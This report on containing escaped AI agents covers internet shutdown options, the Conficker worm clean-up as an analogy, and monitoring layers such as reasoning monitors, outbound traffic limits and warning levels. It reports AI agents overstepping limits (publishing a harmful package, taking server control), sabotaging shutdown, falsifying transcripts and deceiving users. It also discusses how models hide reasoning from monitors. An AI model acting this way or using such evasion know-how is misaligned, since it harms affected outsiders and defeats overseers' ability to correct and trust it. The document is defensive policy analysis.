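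The second option is to shut down the internet to try to stop the system from spreading and coordinating. The largest network companies could withdraw the routing information that directs traffic, but the US would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. It would be more feasible to shut down the root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are in the US, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

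Authorities could also disconnect the physical network. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where network companies pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some. Any of these shutdowns would endanger financial systems, public safety and the control of power and water. People would still have to remove the AI system, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

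The third option is to use two kinds of AI tool against the escaped system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the system and delete it. Both would have to break into machines at least as well as the system does, and digital vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the escaped system's countermeasures. A hunter/killer would also have to stay under human control, because otherwise it would become a second escaped system, but that control might make it too slow or cautious to win.

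Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective or reliable against a system that has spread worldwide. He thinks AI tools are the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative. If authorities used several options, he would deploy the AI tools first, then limit the internet, and keep an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. Closing the networks first would cut off any tool that had to travel through them. Such tools can't immediately cut off a system's power, network or computers, so Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to remove a system that people had already contained.

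The paper leaves out local measures and anything that countries agree on beforehand, so it doesn't show that every late response would fail. Vermeer thinks coordinating in advance could make many regional responses possible. According to Smith and colleagues, participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also stressed the need to have capabilities and a response plan in place before a crisis.

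A few measures could still work after late detection, even if nobody could find the copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence, as Axios recounts. If owners had to renew the licences regularly, a copy on a stolen or unknown chip would stop when the chip's licence expired. Countries with access to these chips would have to agree to require the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it much harder to defeat than today's versions. Because it would not affect chips that people already own, late detection would matter less if authorities had prepared for it years before.

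### What happened to Conficker

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, shows how much a well-organised response can achieve after something has spread. Each day, infected computers checked a new list of 250 internet addresses for instructions. The worm's author needed to control only one address to send new orders, so defenders had to block them all. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet names worked together to block them.

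The author soon released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries, and largely succeeded. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that small mistakes on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the network. The Rendon Group puts the number of updated computers at nearly a million. ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates internet names, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

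Members of the group thought their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from regaining control, and their biggest failure was leaving so many computers infected. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker worm remains ongoing threat* (2012) gives two later counts of infected computers.

| When | Infected machines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Up to 15 million, though others thought this too high | The Rendon Group |
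| A year after release | 5 to 13 million | The Rendon Group |
| When defenders had disabled the control system | About 6.5 million | Dark Reading |
| End of 2011 | 1.7 million | Dark Reading |
| About six years after release | Nearly 1 million | Asghari and colleagues |

The counts come from different methods, so they show the decline only roughly. Asghari and colleagues measured it more carefully with logs from 62 countries. Several had national centres to help people clean their computers, but the centres had no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows.

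*vintage botnets* (pewpewpew, 2015) quotes a passage from the study that puts the median clean-up rate across countries at 37% fewer infected machines after a year. At that rate, the number halves about every 18 months, and 6.5 million infected machines would take some 34 years to fall to one. Clean-up might be faster in an emergency, because some internet providers may have judged that contacting customers about a neutralised worm wasn't worth the trouble.

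An AI system would be harder to neutralise in the same way. Computers infected with Conficker waited for its author's orders, so blocking the addresses left them without any. A copy of a capable model could decide what to do next by itself, and might find a way round a block within hours, whereas Conficker's author took weeks to release each new version. There would also be no single software patch like the one for the flaw that Conficker first used.

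In other ways an AI system would be easier to clean up than Conficker, which could run on ordinary Windows computers and avoided attention by using little of their capacity. A large model needs scarcer hardware and uses much of its capacity whenever it runs, so far fewer machines could host it, and their owners would have more reason to notice.

### Proving that no copy remains

Defenders could count the surviving Conficker infections because the infected computers kept trying to contact addresses the defenders controlled. Even with logs of these attempts, counting was difficult because internet providers often give the same computer a new IP address. The logs recorded 223 million different IP addresses in 2009, many times the number of infected machines. Copies of an AI model might not contact anything investigators could monitor.

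Without such logs, investigators would have to rely partly on the fact that nobody had noticed a copy for some time. Suppose that people have a 0.1% chance each day of noticing a single copy that doesn't multiply. The chance that they miss it for t days is

**exp(−0.001 × t)**

The chance that a single idle copy goes unnoticed takes about 3,000 days, more than eight years, to fall to 5%. In the earlier model, where the system doubled weekly, this took only 57 days. Two months without a sighting are therefore fairly good evidence against a growing system but very weak evidence against an idle copy. Officials who initially thought it 50% likely that one idle copy remained should still think it 41% likely after a year without a sighting. A copy that is switched off may be even harder to notice than this model assumes.

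A company could also wipe every server and later unknowingly restore the AI system from an old backup, just as some people cleaned Conficker from their computers and then reinfected them from a USB stick. If the model's weights are public, investigators can't aim to delete every copy, because anyone can download another. They would instead have to show that no copy was still running with the escaped system's instructions, memory files and stolen logins.

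Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities could be nearly certain if they left some restrictions in place indefinitely or replaced the network and computing equipment. He doubts that anybody would agree to either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. Officials will more likely have to decide how much doubt to accept while businesses and the public press them to restore services.

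One participant in a Washington crisis exercise based on the *AI 2027* scenario recalls that the players lost even though they shut down AI internationally. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. Afterwards the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The anecdote illustrates how a few leftover copies could defeat a worldwide shutdown, but it isn't evidence that they would, because the superintelligence was fictional and the result depended on what the players assumed it could do.

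### Whether the remaining copies would matter

A few surviving copies may be manageable. Copies that have lost access to good hardware may be too slow to do much, as the experiment with 15 television boxes suggests, while defenders would have data centres, electricity and staff. Vermeer thinks this advantage in computing power might make up for the limits that people place on a hunter/killer AI. A hidden copy could also fall further behind newer models each year, although cheaper hardware would give it more places to run.

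Defenders keep this advantage only if their own AI systems remain available and safe to use. In the Washington exercise, the players had switched off the AI systems that might have competed with the hidden one. A total shutdown can therefore help the surviving copies of the hidden system. To shut down systems selectively, officials need to know which ones they can still trust.

Authorities could also protect what the copies might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Good safeguards would make finding every copy less urgent and would also work against criminals using a published model, but engineers would have to install them before the incident. Gruetzemacher adds that backup supplies of food, medicine and power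 would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so officials would be more willing to order one in time.

Conficker is good evidence that partial containment can be enough. Millions of computers stayed infected, yet the worst use anyone made of them seems to have been a campaign to sell fake antivirus software. But somebody had to keep blocking the addresses. In 2008, a security company used the same method against Srizbi, another network of infected computers. It kept the network's operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when the company could no longer afford to continue.

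To partly contain a system that can still copy itself, defenders also have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. If the number of copies would otherwise double every seven days, they have to remove more than 9% each day. The median clean-up rate for the Conficker worm was about 0.13% a day, more than 70 times too slow. If scarce hardware stretched the doubling time to 100 days, defenders would need to remove only 0.7% a day, which they might manage with a determined effort.

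## What monitoring would give earlier warning

Finding every copy of a system that has spread is slow and uncertain, so monitoring is most valuable before the containment window closes. It can shorten the time people take to detect, recognise or stop an incident. Some measures also lengthen the window by making it harder for a system to get out. The table compares the main proposals.

| Layer | What it observes | What it improves | Before or after spread | Who runs it | Main cost | Exists today |
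|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs and reasoning monitors | What agents do and write | Detection, recognition | Before | AI companies | Computing and staff time | Yes, with gaps |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Data leaving the company | Length of the window | Before | AI companies | Slower research | Yes, with gaps |
| Customer checks and usage reports | Who rents chips, and how many | Length of the window, detection | Both, on rented machines | Cloud providers | Customers' privacy | Partly |
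| Alerts from victims and network operators | Intrusions and odd traffic | Detection, attribution | Mostly after | Any affected organisation | Confidential data | Informally |
| Near-miss reports | Failures that did little harm | Recognition next time | Before | Companies and an agency | Trade secrets, reputation | Mostly voluntary |
| Whistleblower channels | Problems that managers have not passed on | Time from recognition to decision | Mostly before | Companies and governments | Confidentiality, mistaken reports | In some places |
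| Drills | How staff and monitors perform | Recognition, response | Both | Companies and governments | Staff time | Occasionally |
| Warning levels | Trends in AI behaviour | Preparation | Before | Analysts and officials | Small | Yes |
| Public transcripts | Conversations that users post | Preparation | Before | A think tank | Small | Yes |
| International monitoring body | Public data, and private data if it gets access | Preparation, detection | Both | Several countries and groups | Surveillance | No |

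### Monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies hold the fullest records of their own agents, so they can shorten the detection delay more than anyone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examined the summer 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In every incident, staff had turned off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

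A real-time monitor could have caught one of Anthropic's incidents. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outsiders' computers. Before publishing it, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that its surroundings were staged and went ahead. A monitor reading that text could have paused the run before any harm occurred. The package was online for only about an hour, so an alert emailed the next morning would have been too late. Anthropic found this incident and two others by reviewing 141,006 test runs in July, and the earliest of the three dated from April.

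Since the summer, OpenAI has begun using its reasoning monitors on research runs, which should speed up detection, and has introduced a 30-minute rule for pausing an agent after an alert, which speeds up the response. On 19 July, that rule would have saved about five hours. It might have saved no time on 27 June, when staff already had an innocent explanation because they had traced the activity to a hacking test. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to contain their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities.

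Reasoning monitors work only while models write down what they are actually doing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that models can hide their reasoning, and they treat missing or inconsistent reasoning as a sign of scheming. The experts they consulted think testing before release will not be enough for the next generation of models, which may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, monitors that read text would become much less useful, and companies would have to rely more on records of what agents do.

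Those records have been fairly trustworthy so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 the agent overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But in none did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in its logs. The July incident is less reassuring, because some agents put false entries in their transcripts and others obtained login details for OpenAI's security tool. Companies therefore need to keep a second record on machines that the agents can't reach.

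Limits on outbound traffic, unlike monitors, can lengthen the containment window. Copying out the weights of the largest Qwen model in the replication tests could take 16 minutes over a fast connection, but would take 26 hours at 10 megabits per second and 11 days at one megabit per second. The invented company that needed 38 hours to detect and stop its agent would have been too late under the 10-megabit limit, but would have had more than nine days to spare under the one-megabit limit.

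The limit has to apply to the whole company, because 100 machines each sending one megabit per second could move the file in under three hours. Researchers would also need exceptions to move their own large files, and each exception is a possible way out. Even a perfect limit wouldn't stop an agent that leaves its weights behind or installs a published model elsewhere.

### Cloud providers, network operators and victims

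A cloud provider can delay the first outside copy by checking customers' identities before renting them machines. An agent without a convincing identity would have to steal an account, recruit a person or find a server to break into, all of which take time and leave more traces. These checks apply to any model, including one with published weights, because the provider checks the customer, not the software.

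Usage reports come later. Suppose that a copy costs $36 a day to run, that the number of copies doubles every seven days, and that the provider reviews any account when its total spending reaches $1,000. If all the copies share an account, the review comes after about 13 days, when there are four copies. If each copy has its own account, the first review comes after 28 days, when there are about 16. A provider could notice the copies sooner by comparing accounts, for example by looking for new customers who run the same software in the same way.

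Comparing accounts intrudes more on customers' privacy. A company's use of chips can reveal that it is preparing a new product, and a government that receives the reports could learn who its critics are and what they are building. A provider could reduce the intrusion by keeping the details to itself and reporting only accounts that fail a second check. Bollinger and colleagues note that the companies that can see this evidence are not the ones watching for AI safety risks, and call for formal agreements to share data with independent monitors.

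Victims usually notice an agent only after it has left its developer's systems, but they can still help if the developer hosts the model and can switch it off. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to the large AI companies when it published its notice on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server's name up to four days earlier. Sharing evidence this way would require a staffed contact at each company and an agreement on what victims can safely share, because the evidence may include passwords and customers' data.

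Hugging Face may also be a poor guide to how quickly other victims would notice. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence. A small firm with no security staff could take far longer, and a network operator would see only unexplained traffic unless someone told it which addresses to look for.

### Near misses, whistleblowers and drills

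Other companies can learn from a near-miss report what to look for before the same thing happens to them. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model spent about an hour getting past its restrictions so that it could post its work publicly, although its instructions said to post results only on Slack. This seems to have done little harm, but staff at another company who had read about it might take a similar alert more seriously.

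Near-miss reporting can shorten recognition time in a later incident, but it rarely helps with the one under way. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants companies to report minor incidents and near misses as well as serious ones, according to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). But companies can only report the near misses they notice, and he says they do not necessarily monitor every setting where such behaviour could appear, particularly their internal use of models. Bollinger and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting, as in aviation and nuclear safety.

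The number of reports is a poor measure of how often incidents happen. The public AI Incident Database (2026) warns that clusters in its records partly reflect what its editors chose to research. One recent cluster came from Kosovo because an editor had looked closely at manipulated media around an election there. If one company reports 50 near misses and another reports five, the first may have worse agents or better monitors.

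Whistleblower channels help when somebody has recognised a danger and the organisation has not acted. At OpenAI, a direct channel to the leaders responsible for incidents might have saved weeks after a team saw the agents' message board in May. But employees would have to suspect that something was seriously wrong, and an outside official would still need time to check the tip. In an incident that lasts hours, a whistleblower is unlikely to be faster than an automatic alert.

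Drills can shorten both recognition and response because staff learn in advance whom to call. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two discussion exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Because participants talk through a crisis, such exercises can expose confusion about authority but can't measure how well a monitor works.

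A company could test its monitoring by planting harmless agents that imitate an escape and timing how long its staff take to notice. If the monitoring caught all of 20 planted agents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would require catching about 300 in a row. Real incidents would also differ from the planted ones, so even a perfect score would be reassuring only about the kinds of escape the testers had imagined.

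### Indicators, indications and warning levels

Officials also need a way to judge whether scattered reports add up to a growing danger. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted Indications and Warning to AI. American intelligence analysts developed this method after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours to watch for, called indicators, and then look for evidence that they have occurred, called indications. For example, self-preservation is an indicator, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials is an indication of it.

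The framework has seven indicators:

- **Scheming** means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation** means exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators or other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception** means creating false beliefs through false statements or important omissions.
- **Self-preservation** means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
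- **Unauthorised resource acquisition** means obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond authorised limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation** means competently pursuing the wrong goal, one that happened to give good results in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift** means gradually becoming less truthful or less compliant with safety rules during use.

One event can be evidence of several indicators. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming.

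Analysts then use the indications to set a warning level.

| Level | Name | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
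| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or active undermining of safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how an official might have used the scale. Each level below comes from applying the published criteria to what people knew on that date.

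| Date | What people knew | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff knew that agents in a test were misusing an internal server | 1 |
| 16 July | The public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but not who was running it | Unclear, because a criminal might have been directing it |
| 21 July | The public knew that the agents were OpenAI's and had come from a test | 2, or 3 on a strict reading |

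On 6 August, 29 days after the agents got onto the internet, the Institute for Security and Technology put the attack at Level 2, together with the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, because they had reached real systems and had all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. An official would have learnt from this rating that dangerous behaviour had moved beyond the laboratory but remained sporadic, and that it was worth asking who else the agents had affected. The rating would not have helped anyone decide which machines to disconnect in July. The February paper did not attach a particular response to each level, since it left practical measures to later publications.

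The criteria also leave room for disagreement, because the published table doesn't make clear how many of them an incident must meet to reach a given level. The institute identified two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and finding two in one system is a criterion for Level 3. It identified three in the UK case, in which an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, and finding three in one case is a criterion for Level 4. Level 2 is defensible because the incidents were few and came from tests, but another analyst could reach Level 3 or 4 from the same facts.

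The indicators would have been more useful than the levels in June. Taking administrator control of a server clearly fits the definition of unauthorised resource acquisition, whatever the purpose of the test, but the event would have rated only Level 1 on the scale because it occurred in a test. The best opportunity to stop an incident can therefore come when its level is low, so officials should not treat a low level as a reason to wait.

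Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that a system may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the highest levels it may act too quickly for people to contain it after they notice. They also acknowledge that it may fail in ways that none of the seven indicators describes.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience collects indications of worrying AI behaviour from ordinary use in its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. Software searches X, the social media site, for posts that mention AI together with a worrying behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discards clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9. Posts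 that score at least 5 count as credible, and the researchers then merge reports of the same incident.

By March 2026, the Observatory had found 698 incidents in 3,391,950 posts collected over five months. The first model passed about 5% of these posts, and the second rated 895 as credible. Almost three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, which allows partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour. None scored 9, and only one scored 8, in which an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

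To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's scores are therefore about as consistent as a human expert's, at least on this small sample. The scores don't establish that a post is genuine, because a screenshot can be faked or leave out what the user asked for. Links to conversations on the AI company's own site are harder to fake.

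The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI therefore explains only part of the increase. Users may still have become better at recognising bad behaviour, or given agents more chances to misbehave.

The Observatory's later figures attracted more alarming headlines, although the earlier figures suggest that July was no worse than late winter. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in the year. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described a "record pace", and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also called it a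 record.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |

The comparison assumes that the counting method stayed the same. Even if it did, the daily rate must have fallen between March and June before it rose again, which doesn't look like steady exponential growth. The attack on Hugging Face became public in mid-July, which may also have prompted more people to post about their own agents.

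The name "loss of control" can also mislead. Most of the recorded cases did no serious damage. In one from August, a personal agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user, then apologised but couldn't put the person back. More seriously, some agents imitated their users' writing style to approve their own actions. Arab48 reports that the share of more severe cases has risen. None of these cases meets the narrow definition of loss of control.

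User-posted transcripts are good evidence that behaviour seen in laboratories also occurs in real use, and good evidence of which kinds of behaviour are worth studying. They can't show how common the behaviour is. As Eastern Eye (2026) explains, somebody has to notice an incident, think it important and post it on X before the Observatory can count it, and most of the people who do so are software developers. Agents in a company's internal tests have no users who would post about them. The Observatory would probably not have detected the July attack until the news broke, and it would miss a copy of an agent running unnoticed on a stranger's server.

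Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their method could eventually support emergency response, because software can collect a public post within minutes, while incident databases can take days, weeks or months to add a report. That speed could help if many users of one product suddenly posted about the same behaviour. The July figures came out on 28 August, so for now the Observatory mainly provides forewarning. It has asked the British government to require companies to monitor and report serious incidents, and to give authorities emergency powers that might include temporary limits on some AI services.

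### An international monitoring body

No organisation combines such public evidence with cloud records, financial data and reports from companies in different countries. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to do this. It would monitor highly capable AI systems, look for signs that they were exceeding their authority, and share its findings before the situation became irreversible. It would not regulate companies or respond to emergencies. They argue that an organisation responsible for both monitoring and response would probably do neither well.

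The body would be federated, so national AI safety institutes, universities, charities and individual researchers could each monitor part of the evidence under shared standards while staying independent. One group might follow companies' chip purchases while another looked for odd agent behaviour in developer forums. AI tools would do the first search and people would judge the results. The body would also record small, contained failures, because these can be early signs of something worse.

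Monitoring could cover much more than public posts. Bollinger and colleagues list satellite images of data centres, energy use, unusual financial activity, access to critical infrastructure and messages between agents as evidence for a full monitoring system. Much of this evidence is private. They hope that AI safety institutes could help monitors get access to it, since the UK institute already tests some models before release. But the institute relies on companies to cooperate and has no legal power to make them.

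The proposal compares the body with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses public information to support its monitoring of nuclear material. The agency also has formal safeguards, but the new body would begin with public information and no right to inspect anything. Bollinger and colleagues accept that monitoring public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They think philanthropic money could pay to start the work now, and they rank lasting funding from outside the AI industry as the most valuable structural change.

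Such a body would help most with incidents that cross borders or develop slowly. It might notice that three countries were investigating the same agent under different names, or that hospitals in several places had come to depend on one system. Where dependence grows slowly, it could also track how well people supervise the system. Bollinger and colleagues cite military officers who approved the outputs of an AI targeting system in as little as 20 seconds. An approval log would record a human decision each time, and only the timing would suggest that nobody was really checking.

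### Objections and replies

A system that monitors every prompt, payment and rented chip could become a tool for watching people. This objection applies most to the international proposal, and one of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees observed that open-source investigators are already reproducing surveillance techniques. The strongest reply is to start by monitoring AI companies' internal agents. This would slightly reduce employees' privacy without affecting the public's, and the most serious known incidents of 2026 began in internal tests and research. The Observatory has also kept its intrusion fairly small by using posts that people chose to publish and removing their usernames. Compulsory reports about cloud customers are harder to defend unless the law limits who can see them and for what purpose.

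Starting with internal agents also reduces false alarms. If 100,000 of the 10 million daily runs in the earlier example were internal research, checking only those would produce about 100 false alarms a day, which two people could review. The error rate might be higher in research, where agents do stranger things, but companies can pause a run and investigate with little disruption.

Monitoring that starts with AI companies depends on them to look for incidents and report what they find. Bollinger and colleagues say that companies have weakened safety commitments under competitive pressure, and advise analysts to treat the companies' safety announcements like claims from any other interested party. They warn that dramatic stories of AI "going rogue" can also serve a commercial purpose. Outside evaluators could plant test agents without telling the monitoring team, and victims' logs could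 be used to check the developer's account, as they were in July. Neither method would reveal an incident that a company hid and that left no trace outside it. Authorities would need a legal right to inspect the company's records, or an employee willing to speak, to learn of such an incident.

The hardest objection is that no company monitor, outbound limit or customer check applies when someone runs a model with published weights on private hardware. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that a developer can monitor and restrict a model it hosts, but has very little control over one it has released. Cloud providers can still check people who rent chips to run a released model, and victims can still report what it does to them. But if the model spreads between private machines, better monitoring at AI companies may provide no warning.

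### Which layers act inside the containment window

Before an agent spreads, each hour that monitoring cuts from the detection delay adds an hour of warning time. After it spreads, even a sensor ten times as sensitive brings the first detection forward by at most 3.3 doubling times. The monitoring layers closest to the agent are therefore the most valuable, as long as a company hosts it.

Continuously monitoring agents' actions and reasoning reduces detection time the most, and rehearsed rules for pausing agents reduce the time needed for recognition and response. Limits on outbound traffic and checks on cloud customers give staff more time to act. All of these can work within hours if companies have prepared them. When an agent has attacked somebody else but its model is still on its developer's computers, as happened in July, an alert from the victim can also arrive in time.

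Near-miss reports, warning levels and the Observatory mainly help people prepare. A company that learns in May what an escape looks like may recognise one in July, but none of these sources is likely to reveal that escape while it can still be stopped. Usage reports and an international body would mostly detect copies that had already spread, though this would still leave fewer for people to remove. Whistleblowers could give warning in time to stop an incident or only after copies had spread, depending on how many days the incident lasts and how soon somebody listens.

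The easiest improvement for companies may be to apply their existing monitoring to their own experiments, as OpenAI has begun to do. No comparable monitoring exists for a published model on private hardware, so the time available depends mainly on how quickly the model can spread.
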